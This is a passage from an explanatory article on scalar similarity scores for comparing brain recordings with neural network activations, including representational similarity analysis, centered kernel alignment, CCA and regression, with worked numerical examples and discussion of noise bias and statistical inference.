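# Scalar measures of similarity between brain recordings and model activations: RSA, encoding and decoding regression, CCA and Procrustes

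## What is compared, and what counts as the same

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often want to know how closely a brain, or one area of it, resembles an artificial neural network, a program in which layers of simple numerical units pass values forward from an input, such as an image, to an output, such as a label. The usual method is to present the same stimuli to the brain and the network, then reduce the two sets of responses to a single number, a similarity score. Researchers use these scores to rank models of vision, match network layers with areas of cortex, or compare one animal with another.

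The computational neuroscientist Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, cites a review that counted well over thirty similarity scores. Some compare geometry, meaning whether two systems arrange their responses in the same shape. The best known of these are representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Others measure how well the activity of one system predicts the activity of the other, usually by linear regression. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance first line up the two sets of responses as well as possible and then measure how closely they agree. Different scores often give conflicting results for the same systems, according to *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025).

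### Two tables with the same rows

All of these scores start from the same kind of data. An experimenter picks n stimuli, such as photographs, and measures brain activity on many channels while a person or animal looks at each one. The channels may be single neurons near implanted electrodes, sensors on the scalp (EEG) or just outside it (MEG), or voxels, the small blocks of tissue in which functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. A *unit* is any one of these channels or a single activation in a layer of a model.

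Brain responses vary from one presentation to the next, so experimenters usually show each stimulus several times and reduce the repeats to one value per unit. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues describe how in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025). For neurons, the simplest way is to count spikes in a fixed window after the stimulus appears. For EEG and MEG, experimenters average the signal over repeats. For fMRI, they fit a regression model to estimate the strength of each voxel's response to each stimulus. Van den Bosch and colleagues advise dividing this estimate by the voxel's noise level, because voxels differ greatly in reliability.

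Averaging discards both the trial-to-trial variation and the time course, and most scores don't account for either. In *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2025) note that the standard methods generally assume responses are deterministic and static. They show that these methods can miss key differences between systems whose responses are noisy and change over time.

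The brain recording and the model each have a response matrix, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. X is the recording's matrix, with p columns, and Y is the model's, with q columns. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded responses to 5,760 images at 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. The top layer of their best model had 1,250 outputs, so X would be 5,760 by 168 and Y would be 5,760 by 1,250.

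Each row holds the responses to the same image in both tables, but the columns don't correspond, even if the tables have the same number of them. Column 17 is a neuron in X and a model output in Y, and nothing pairs the two. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give the example of a network and a copy of it with the units in a different order. Subtracting one table from the other, cell by cell, would make the two networks look different, although the order of the units is arbitrary.

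### Where the scores come from

The oldest way around this problem comes from psychology. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square need not be square; it need only be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of, say, a green flash. On this view, the relations between stimuli should match. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, applied the same idea to brain data. Their method tabulates how dissimilar the responses to each pair of stimuli are, once for the brain and once for the model, and compares the two tables, so nobody has to pair neurons with model units. Yamins and colleagues (2014) instead fitted a pairing. For each recorded site, they found the weighted sum of model outputs that best matched its responses to some images, then tested the prediction on new ones. Their best model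 explained 48.5% of the explainable variance (the part of the response that is not noise) at the median site, almost twice as much as the best models they compared it with. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, combined several neural and behavioural benchmarks into one score and opened a public website that ranks models by it. Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem when comparing networks with each other. Raghu and colleagues introduced CCA for this in 2017, and Morcos and colleagues modified it in 2018. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued against CCA and popularised CKA, and in 2021 Williams and colleagues reworked several of these scores into true distances.

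### A worked example

A small example with four pictures as stimuli shows how the scores can differ. Pictures 1 and 2 show animals, and pictures 3 and 4 show vehicles. The object is large in pictures 1 and 3 and small in pictures 2 and 4. Recording R has two units, model A has two, and model B has one.

| Stimulus | R, unit 1 | R, unit 2 | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
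| 1 (animal, large) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (animal, small) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 (vehicle, large) | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 (vehicle, small) | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

R responds strongly to category and weakly to size. Model A responds to the same two features with the strengths swapped. Model B responds only to category, and as strongly as R does.

Either model could be called more like R. A preserves every distinction in R, but the difference between animals and vehicles, which accounts for most of the variation in R, is nearly hidden in A by other variation. B reproduces that difference perfectly.

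### Centring, the Gram matrix and principal components

A few pieces of algebra recur in nearly all the scores. The first is *centring*, which means subtracting each column's mean so that every unit's responses average to zero over the stimuli. This removes each unit's baseline activity. From here on, every X and Y has centred columns. In the example, each column already sums to zero.

The second is the *Gram matrix*, XXᵀ. It has one row and one column per stimulus, and its entry for stimuli i and j is the inner product of their response patterns: multiply the two rows of X unit by unit and add up. For stimuli 1 and 2 in R that gives 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3. The first rows of the three Gram matrices are

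- R: 5, 3, −3, −5
- A: 5, −3, 3, −5
- B: 4, 4, −4, −4

In R, the picture closest to the large animal is the small animal, while in A it is the large vehicle. A Gram matrix is n by n however many units there were, so a 168-site recording can be compared directly with a 1,250-unit layer. The Gram matrix G also determines every distance between response patterns, since the squared distance between patterns i and j equals G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij. For stimuli 1 and 2 in R, this is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4, so the distance is 2.

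The third piece is the *principal component*. Each stimulus can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component has a *singular value*, whose square is the sum of the squared positions of the points along it. R has singular values 4 and 2. Their squares are 16 and 4, so category accounts for 80% of the response variance and size for 20%. A also has singular values 4 and 2, but size accounts for the 80%. B has only one singular value, 4.

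In symbols, X = USVᵀ. Each column of U gives the stimuli's positions along one component, rescaled to length one. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, and V records how the units combine to make each component. Then XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ, which does not contain V, the only factor that refers to individual units. Much of the disagreement between scores comes from whether they also remove S.

### The ladder of allowed changes

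Two response matrices can differ in ways that a researcher does not care about. An *invariance* of a score is a change to a response matrix that does not affect the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes six groups of such changes and arranges them in a hierarchy. Centring removes the changes that only add a constant to a unit's responses. The remaining groups are ordered so that scores invariant to higher groups treat more pairs of systems as equivalent.

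The smallest change is reordering the units, which hardly anyone would count as a real difference. Next comes rotation (and reflection), which replaces the units with mixtures of them while keeping every distance and angle between response patterns. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give a reason to disregard rotations. Suppose a downstream neuron reads the population by taking a weighted sum, with a penalty proportional to the sum of its squared weights. After a rotation, it can rotate its weights to match and read out exactly the same signal with the same penalty. They caution that decodability may be an imperfect proxy for what a system does, and cite recurrent networks that solve a task with similar dynamics but different geometry. Disregarding rotations also doesn't make sense when the axes have fixed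 meanings. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings with axes such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", which a rotation would mix with the others.

Uniform scaling multiplies the whole matrix by one positive number. Spikes per second and model activations have no common scale, so most researchers are willing to ignore differences of this kind.

The loosest standard of sameness allows any invertible linear map, which can stretch or shrink directions by different amounts but cannot collapse any of them to zero. Halving the first column of R and doubling the second gives model A exactly, so R and A count as the same by this standard. No rotation or uniform scaling turns R into A, because their Gram matrices differ by more than a constant factor. An invertible linear map cannot turn R into B, because B lacks a dimension.

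Raghu and colleagues defended treating responses as the same when an invertible linear map relates them, because the next layer of a network could undo any such map by adjusting its weights, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but raise three objections. First, they prove that if two response matrices of equal width each have as many independent columns as there are stimuli, some invertible map turns one into the other, so a score that ignores such maps must rate them identically against any third matrix. This could easily happen in an fMRI study with a few hundred images and several thousand voxels. Second, training depends on scale, since gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance. Third, the large principal components are similar across networks trained from different random starting points, so their size seems to be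 a real property of what the networks learned. A score that ignores size gives the same result for two networks that agree only in their largest components as for two that agree only in their smallest.

The first objection seems decisive when there are few stimuli. The others depend more on the question. R and A are equivalent if the question is what a readout could extract with weights of any magnitude, but not if large weights are penalized, because reading size out of R takes weights twice as large as reading it out of A.

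| Change to a response matrix | What it preserves | Scores it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | every value, up to column order | RSA, CKA, Procrustes similarity, CCA |
| Rotation or reflection | distances and angles between response patterns | RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA, Procrustes similarity, CCA |
| Uniform scaling | angles, and ratios of distances | RSA, CKA, Procrustes similarity, CCA |
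| Any invertible linear map | the set of signals a linear readout can produce | CCA |

Choosing a score therefore means choosing which of these differences to ignore, even if unintentionally. Regression does not fit neatly into the table because it treats the model and the recording differently. When the recording is predicted from the model with no penalty on the weights, applying an invertible linear map to the model's matrix leaves the score unchanged, but applying one to the recording can change the score.

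### Symmetric scores and true distances

This asymmetry makes regression a *one-way* score. In the example, R predicts B perfectly because B is R's first unit, but B predicts R's first unit perfectly and its second not at all. RSA, CKA, CCA and Procrustes are *symmetric*, so swapping the two systems gives the same number. In his essay for The Transmitter, Williams warns against confusing the two kinds of score. A high regression score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means that both organise their information in the same way.

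Besides being symmetric, a true distance obeys the *triangle inequality*: the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. Many similarity scores are cosines or correlations, and subtracting such a score from 1 to get a distance can break this rule. For example, for three arrows at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, one minus the cosine is 0.29 for each neighbouring pair but 1 for the outer pair, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58. Using the angle itself as the distance avoids this problem, since 45 + 45 = 90. Williams and colleagues do the same with averages of canonical correlations by taking the arccosine (the angle whose cosine is the score).

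Some similarity measures violate the triangle inequality on real data. Among 48 mouse brain regions, a dissimilarity based on one minus a regularised mean canonical correlation violated it for 17 of 1,128 pairs, and a standard form of RSA did so for 14. Among 100,000 randomly sampled pairs of artificial networks, the first measure failed for 10,128. These failures matter most when clustering many systems, because two members of one cluster could be far apart. On the mouse data, switching from the uncorrected measure to the true distance changed the tree of clustered brain regions, though most of it stayed the same. With one recording and two candidate models, the triangle inequality matters much less, because the models rank the same whether one reports the cosine or the angle.

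## Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares two dissimilarity tables, one for the recording and one for the model. Each is called a *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM) and has one row and one column per stimulus. An RDM is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so n stimuli give n(n − 1)/2 entries to compare, which is 6 for the four pictures in the worked example and 1,891 for a study with 62 images. Filling in the RDMs and comparing them each require a choice of formula, and these choices can change which model ranks as most similar to the recording.

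### Measuring the distance between two responses

For two stimuli, let δ be the difference between their response patterns, a row vector with one entry for each of the p units. Let Σ be the p-by-p covariance matrix of the noise, which contains the trial-to-trial variance of each unit and the noise covariance of each pair of units. Most studies use one of four distances.

| Distance | Formula | What it ignores |
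|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation of the two patterns across units | the average response of each pattern over units, and its overall strength |
| Squared Euclidean | δδᵀ, the sum of the squared differences | which units carry the difference; any rotation of the patterns |
| Squared Mahalanobis | δΣ⁻¹δᵀ | any invertible mixing of the units that acts on signal and noise alike |
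| Crossnobis | δ₁Σ⁻¹δ₂ᵀ, where δ₁ and δ₂ come from independent splits of the data | the same as Mahalanobis, and on average the inflation that noise causes |

Squared Euclidean distance is the easiest distance to interpret. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, note that if the noise is equally strong in every direction, two systems with the same Euclidean RDM carry the same information about the stimuli, since a readout can undo the rotation between them. The RDM does not capture how single units respond. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show two simulated populations whose neurons respond quite differently to the angle of an edge but whose RDMs are identical, because one set of patterns is a shifted and rotated copy of the other.

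Correlation distance was the classical choice for RSA. It equals half the squared Euclidean distance between two patterns after subtracting each pattern's mean over units and scaling it to length one. One reason to subtract the mean in fMRI is that each voxel pools many neurons, which exaggerates activity shared by the whole region. The scaling is harder to justify. As van den Bosch and colleagues explain, two stimuli that evoke almost no response leave patterns of pure noise, whose correlation is near 0 and distance therefore near 1, even though the recording can't distinguish the stimuli. In MEG data, this has the odd effect that distances start near 1 and fall once the stimulus appears.

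Correlation distance also depends on the choice of axes, unlike Euclidean distance. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used RSA to compare nine measures of word frequency with nine ratings of emotional tone as explanations of how quickly people recognise 4,026 English words. Frequency won by every method on the full set. In random samples of 50 words, RSA with correlation distance selected frequency 72.8% of the time. This rose to 99.0% after each set of features was rotated onto its principal components, which leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged. In the worked example, correlation distance is uninformative or undefined, because every correlation across two units is +1 or −1 and no correlation can be computed from model B's single unit.

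Mahalanobis distance measures the same difference as Euclidean distance, but relative to the noise. Differences along directions in which responses vary a lot from trial to trial count for less, because a downstream readout could rely on them less. This matters most for fMRI, EEG and MEG, where neighbouring channels share much of their noise. Σ is hard to estimate with many channels and few measurements, so van den Bosch and colleagues recommend shrinking the estimate towards a simpler matrix or using only each channel's own noise level. Spike counts need different handling because a neuron's variability grows with its firing rate. The usual remedies are to take square roots of the counts first or to use a distance designed for Poisson noise.

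### Why noise inflates distances

A recording never gives δ itself, only δ plus some error ε. The squared length of the measured difference is

(δ + ε)(δ + ε)ᵀ = δδᵀ + 2δεᵀ + εεᵀ.

Over many repetitions of the experiment, the middle term averages to zero because positive and negative errors cancel. The last term is a sum of squares, so its contributions cannot cancel. The expected distance is therefore the true distance plus the total noise variance of the difference, so two stimuli with identical true responses always seem to differ.

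In the worked example, suppose that averaging over repeats leaves a noise variance of 1 in each unit's response to each picture. The difference between two pictures then has a noise variance of 2 per unit, and R has two units, so every squared distance rises by 4 on average. The true distances of 4, 16 and 20 become 8, 20 and 24, which are still in the same order. Now suppose the experimenters showed picture 3 only a quarter as often, so that its noise variance is 4. Every squared distance that involves picture 3 then rises by 10 on average. The distance between pictures 1 and 3 goes from 16 to 26, while the distance between pictures 1 and 4 goes from 20 to 24, so their order reverses. Correlated errors can also distort the order. If two stimuli always follow each other closely in the scanner, they share some noise, and their distance comes out too small compared with the others.

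The remedy is to avoid multiplying any error by itself. A researcher divides the repeats into independent splits, such as separate scanner runs, and obtains one estimate of the difference from each. Multiplying two of these estimates gives

(δ + ε₁)(δ + ε₂)ᵀ = δδᵀ + δε₂ᵀ + ε₁δᵀ + ε₁ε₂ᵀ.

The last three terms average to zero because ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and average to zero, which leaves the true distance. With more than two splits, one averages the products over all pairs of different splits. Crossnobis, short for cross-validated Mahalanobis, is this product with Σ⁻¹ in the middle. If the true distance is zero, the estimate averages zero, so individual estimates are sometimes negative. Van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping the negative values, since deleting them or replacing them with zeros would undo the correction.

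The correction increases the variance of the estimate. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) derives the increase for normally distributed noise. With M splits, the ordinary estimate averages all M² products, while the corrected one averages only M(M − 1). For two stimuli with identical true responses, this makes the corrected estimate's variance M/(M − 1) times as large, which is double with two splits and 11% more with ten.

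Their simulations show that cross-validation protects against bias from unevenly correlated noise but loses some statistical power. They compared two models of four stimuli, one grouping stimulus 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the other grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, which are the category and size groupings of the worked example. The simulated data were pure noise, with a small correlation (0.15) between the errors of neighbouring stimuli, as can happen when stimuli are presented in a fixed order during a scan. Ordinary distances favoured the first model in about 77% of runs, while cross-validated distances, computed from independent splits, favoured each model in half the runs. When the researchers made the noise independent and added a real signal, however, ordinary distances picked the correct model more often, whatever the number of splits.

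A recent refinement partly offsets that drawback. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) shows that the cross-validated squared Euclidean distance equals the average distance between the two stimuli across splits, minus the average distance between each stimulus and itself across splits. If the experimenter assigned trials to splits at random, the first average can also include distances between the two stimuli within a split, so it uses more data. On one MEG data set this made the distances slightly more consistent between recording sessions, and in simulations it brought them closer to the true values. The refinement can't be used when the order of stimuli is fixed, because errors within a split may then be correlated, which would bring the bias back.

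Caplette and Lippé also propose a cross-validated correlation distance, which is how well each stimulus's pattern correlates with itself across splits minus how well the two stimuli's patterns correlate with each other. In MEG data, this distance starts near zero and rises after the stimulus appears, as expected. It still cannot remove the bias completely, because noise pulls every correlation towards zero. This is another reason to prefer Euclidean or Mahalanobis distances when the data allow.

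### Comparing two RDMs

The worked example has no noise, so plain squared Euclidean distances will do. The six pairs of pictures give

| Pair | What differs | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | size | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 1–3 | category | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 1–4 | both | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 2–3 | both | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 2–4 | category | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 3–4 | size | 4 | 16 | 0 |

Each RDM is now a list of six numbers, and several statistics can compare two such lists. *Cosine similarity* multiplies the lists entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the Euclidean lengths of both lists. *Pearson correlation* does the same after subtracting each list's mean. *Spearman correlation* replaces the distances with their ranks and then computes Pearson. All three ignore the overall scale of the distances. Pearson correlation also ignores any constant added to all distances, so it is unaffected by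 noise bias that is the same for every pair. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the distances. Cosine similarity keeps the zero point, where two stimuli are indistinguishable, so it makes sense only for distances that are noise-free or cross-validated.

The zero point of the distances can matter. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated two models with the same categories that differed only in the ratio of within-category to between-category distances. Cosine similarity on cross-validated distances could distinguish the models, but Pearson correlation could not, because subtracting the mean removes that ratio.

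The table gives each statistic's score for the two models of R and, in the last column, for a baseline model that predicts the same distance for every pair.

| Statistic | R against A | R against B | R against equal distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.04 | 0.97 | undefined |
| Spearman | 0.50 | 0.87 | undefined |
| ρₐ | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

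Every statistic scores B above A, although B does not distinguish a large animal from a small one and A preserves every distinction in R. This is because RSA scores depend on the relative sizes of the distinctions. Pictures that differ in both respects are furthest apart in both R and A, but R and A differ on all the other pairs. Their Pearson correlation is therefore almost zero, while their Spearman correlation is higher because they share the top rank.

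A's cosine of 0.79 is lower than the 0.89 scored by a model that predicts only that all pictures differ equally. Distances are positive numbers, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore advise judging cosine scores against this kind of baseline.

B's Spearman score is also somewhat inflated, but by ties. B predicts only two levels of distance, so many of its ranks are tied. Ties reduce the spread of the ranks, and Spearman's formula divides by that spread. The statistic ρₐ removes this advantage for coarse models by averaging the Spearman correlation over random ways of breaking the ties. With ρₐ, B drops from 0.87 to 0.69 and A from 0.50 to 0.46.

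### Distances that share a stimulus

Pearson, Spearman and cosine all ignore the dependence between entries of an RDM. The distances 1–2 and 1–3 both depend on the measured response to stimulus 1, so an error in that response shifts both. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate that, when the true responses are identical and the noise is equal and independent, two distances have a correlation of 0.25 if they share a stimulus and zero if they do not. In a study with 92 images, all 4,186 distances come from only 92 measured patterns.

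Because the errors partly go together, some features of an RDM are much noisier than others, and the average of all the distances is the noisiest. With 40 stimuli, its variance is 40 times that of most other directions in the space of possible RDMs. *Whitening* corrects for this. If d and m are the lists of distances from the data and the model, and V is the expected covariance of the distances' errors, the whitened cosine is

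dᵀV⁻¹m / √(dᵀV⁻¹d · mᵀV⁻¹m).

The matrix V⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy directions. In the worked example, this reduces the weight of the average distance, which was nearly all that R and A had in common, so A's score drops from 0.79 to 0.47. Whitening cannot change the Pearson correlations in this example, because the differences that remain after subtracting the average all lie in equally noisy directions. For ordinary squared distances, and assuming equal, independent noise, the whitened cosine is identical to linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), the subject of the next section.

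In earlier simulations by members of the same group, RSA that ignored the dependence between distances chose the correct model 3–12% less often than an optimal likelihood-based test. Diedrichsen and colleagues then simulated three published fMRI designs, two with finger movements and one with 92 object images. Whitening brought RSA close to the optimal test in many cases, and the advantage of whitening grew with the number of stimuli. The simulated noise was normally distributed, as the optimal test assumes, so the margin could differ on real recordings.

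The current toolbox paper by van den Bosch and colleagues gives a procedure for making this choice, based on whether the noise is equal and independent across stimuli, whether there are independent repeats, and whether the model predicts the relative sizes of the distances or only their order.

| Data | Model predicts relative sizes | Model predicts only order |
|---|---|---|
| Even noise, repeats | crossnobis with whitened cosine, or Mahalanobis with whitened Pearson | Mahalanobis with ρₐ |
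| Even noise, no repeats | Mahalanobis with linear CKA | Mahalanobis with ρₐ |
| Uneven noise, repeats | crossnobis with whitened cosine | crossnobis with ρₐ |
| Uneven noise, no repeats | redesign the experiment | redesign the experiment |

These recommendations are well founded, but they do not guarantee the best result on every kind of data. Gao and colleagues simulated 121 voxels responding to 200 stimuli over three runs, and measured how often RSA identified the model that had generated the data rather than a close rival. When noise was correlated between neighbouring voxels, RSA identified the correct model 66.5% of the time with crossnobis and 59.8% with squared Euclidean distance. With independent noise, the two were about equal, at 62.3% and 63.2%. Correlation distance did far better than either, at 88.2% with correlated noise and 91.4% with independent noise. Gao and colleagues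 compared RDMs only with ordinary Pearson and Spearman correlations, not with the whitened cosine that the toolbox pairs with crossnobis. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that researchers should simulate their planned experiment before relying on a general rule.

### Generalising to new people and new stimuli

A study might find that one model's RDM correlates better than another's with the recordings from 20 people who saw 60 pictures. Researchers have usually tested such a difference with a t-test across people, which supports a conclusion only about new people looking at the same 60 pictures. Most claims about vision concern pictures in general, so the 60 pictures are a sample too, just as the 20 people are.

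Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, developed a method that treats both people and stimuli as samples. It uses the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new data sets from the old one, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. Resampling people and stimuli together exaggerates the uncertainty because it counts the measurement noise three times, whereas resampling either one alone counts it once. Doubling the sum of the variances from the two separate bootstraps and subtracting the variance from the joint bootstrap counts each source of variation once.

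They tested the method on simulated data, where the correct answer was known, using AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, in place of a brain. They treated one of its layers as the true model, simulated voxels by averaging the activity of nearby units, added realistic fMRI noise, and tested which layer best explained the resulting data. With at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli, the estimated uncertainty was close to the actual scatter across repeated simulations. With fewer stimuli, the method overestimated the uncertainty, which makes it cautious. With very few subjects, it underestimated the uncertainty, but a simple correction factor fixes this. A wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3% of simulations, but this is weaker evidence for the method than the match between estimated and actual scatter, because the true layer did predict best on average.

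Schütt and colleagues also compared the statistics from the previous section on the same simulated data. The whitened cosine separated the layers best. Rank correlations surprisingly matched or beat the unwhitened Pearson and cosine, which makes them useful to researchers who do not trust their models to predict the exact sizes of dissimilarities. More data of any kind helped, but extra stimuli helped most because results varied more between stimuli than between simulated subjects.

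Better statistics alone cannot correct for distortions introduced by measurement. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen give a deliberately extreme example with eight stimuli made of horizontal or vertical bars. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, neurons respond to edges of a particular angle at a particular place. Two stimuli with opposite angles in the same places therefore drive separate neurons and produce very different neural responses. But a voxel pools neurons that prefer different angles at one place, so the same two stimuli produce nearly the same voxel pattern. For this set of stimuli, the RDM of the voxels should correlate negatively with the RDM of the neurons they contain. In the AlexNet simulations, analyses that ignored how voxels average over space and features systematically favoured the wrong layer. Fitting the amount of averaging to the data,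 and testing on separate data, mostly solved the problem. A later section covers confounds from the selection of stimuli.

### Reweighting the features

Ordinary RSA uses the model's RDM unchanged. If the RDM contains squared Euclidean distances, it is the sum of one RDM per principal component, because squared distances add up over perpendicular directions. Stretching a component by a factor w multiplies its RDM by w². *Reweighted RSA* finds the non-negative weights for the component RDMs that make their sum best fit the recording's RDM.

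In the worked example, model A's RDM is the sum of a category part, with a distance of 4 between any animal and any vehicle, and a size part, with a distance of 16 between any large and any small object. Multiplying the category part by 4 and dividing the size part by 4 gives R's RDM, so A's score rises to 1. Model B has only a category part, so no weight can raise its Pearson correlation above 0.97. Reweighting therefore moves A ahead of B.

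Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, did this on a realistic scale. They computed crossnobis RDMs for the human inferior temporal (IT) cortex from fMRI recordings of 24 people viewing 62 images of faces, bodies, objects and places. They compared these with nine image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2018, from 8 to 201 layers deep. For each layer, they used 3,020 other photographs to find the 100 principal components with the most variance, then computed one RDM per component for the 62 test images. They fitted weights for the components within each layer, then weights for the layers. They always fitted on one group of people and images and tested on others, so that the added flexibility would not inflate the models' scores.

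On average, the trained networks explained 21% of the explainable variance in the IT distances before the fitting within layers and 48% after it. Untrained networks with random weights improved only from 12% to 21%, so training on object recognition had supplied useful features that the fitting could use. Storrs and colleagues describe trained networks like these as having "the right features in the wrong proportions".

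Within-layer fitting also reduced the differences between the networks. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the natural variation between people. Afterwards none did, and a network's score had no detectable relation to its depth or its accuracy at recognising objects. Three of the nine networks predicted the held-out people's RDMs about as well as other people's brains did. Fitting also changed which layers matched which area. Before fitting, the best match for both V1 and IT was a little past the middle of the network, so the scores did not show the familiar finding that early layers resemble V1 and late layers resemble IT. After fitting, the best match was 48% of the way through the network for V1 and 70% for IT.

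Fixed RSA therefore tests whether a model gives its features the same relative importance as the brain does, while reweighted RSA tests whether the model's features, in any proportions, could reproduce the brain's arrangement of the stimuli. Storrs and colleagues suggest leaving models unfitted when asking whether visual experience alone explains how common each feature is in the brain, because fitting would replace the proportions that experience produced in the model. They suggest fitting models when asking how complex the features in an area are. Reweighting brings RSA closer to encoding regression but is less flexible, because it fits one non-negative weight per component, whereas regression fits a separate weight from every model unit to every recorded unit.

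Higher scores after fitting do not necessarily make it easier to choose between models. Gao and colleagues simulated voxels driven by ten features and compared the true model with a rival that had one of the ten wrong. They reweighted each model by using regression to predict each voxel from the model's features, then compared RDMs on held-out stimuli. At low noise, reweighting raised the true model's score from 0.37 to 0.62 and the rival's from 0.33 to 0.59. At high noise, reweighted RSA picked the true model 72% of the time, compared with 75% for fixed RSA. When the noise was correlated between voxels, the rates were 68% and 73%. The rival had nine of the ten features right, and the fitting could use those just as well as it could in the true model.

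## Centered kernel alignment and its link to representational similarity analysis

RSA compares tables of how different the responses to each pair of stimuli are. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of how similar they are, namely the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Linear CKA, the usual version, is the cosine similarity of the two matrices. Writing ⟨K, L⟩ for the sum of the entry-by-entry products and ‖K‖ for the length (the square root of the sum of squared entries),

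CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

In the worked example, the first rows of the Gram matrices of R and A are 5, 3, −3, −5 and 5, −3, 3, −5. The products of their matching entries are 25, −9, −9 and 25, which add up to 32. The other three rows also give 32 each, so the numerator is 128. Both matrices have length √272, so the CKA of R and A is 128/272 = 0.47. The same calculation gives 0.97 for R and B.

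A second formula gives the same number without any n-by-n matrix. The sum ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of XXᵀYYᵀ, and a trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front. The trace of YᵀXXᵀY is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY, so

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Each entry of XᵀY is, up to a constant, the covariance of one recorded unit with one model unit, so the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances of all such pairs. CKA is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when every unit in the recording is uncorrelated with every unit in the model. The second formula also takes less computation when there are many stimuli. For the 5,760 images and 168 recording sites of Yamins and colleagues, the Gram matrices would be 5,760 × 5,760, while the largest matrix in the second formula is 1,250 × 1,250.

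Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is the same as two older measures, the RV coefficient from 1976 and Tucker's congruence coefficient from 1951.

### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling but changes when individual directions are stretched. Any invertible linear map is a rotation, then a separate rescaling of each axis, then another rotation (with reflections allowed), so a score that is invariant to both rotation and the scale of each unit is invariant to all invertible linear maps. CCA has this invariance, which is one reason the group looked for a replacement.

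"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (2019) compared similarity measures on a case with a known answer. It used ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, all trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one at the same depth. The test left out the output layer, so guessing among the other nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

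Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several versions of CCA. The numerator of CKA alone, which statisticians use to test whether two sets of variables are independent, reached 22.2%. Most of CKA's accuracy therefore came from dividing by the norms of the matrices, presumably because layers with large activations otherwise get high similarity scores with every layer.

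CKA did not outperform the other scores on every kind of network. On Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, all the scores identified matching layers better than chance, and one version of CCA was among the best. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth in twin networks have the same function. That is reasonable for twin networks, but when one of the systems is a brain, there are no known correct matches to test against.

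Kornblith and colleagues also checked CKA against the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations, rather than against layer position. They made the same network eight times deeper, and its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.9%. By CKA, more than half of the deeper network's layers were very similar to the last one. The simple classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little.

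CKA has since become common in neuroscience too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, describe it as widely used for both artificial and biological systems, but show that recording only some of the neurons biases the usual estimates. A later section discusses this bias.

### Why centred RSA equals linear CKA

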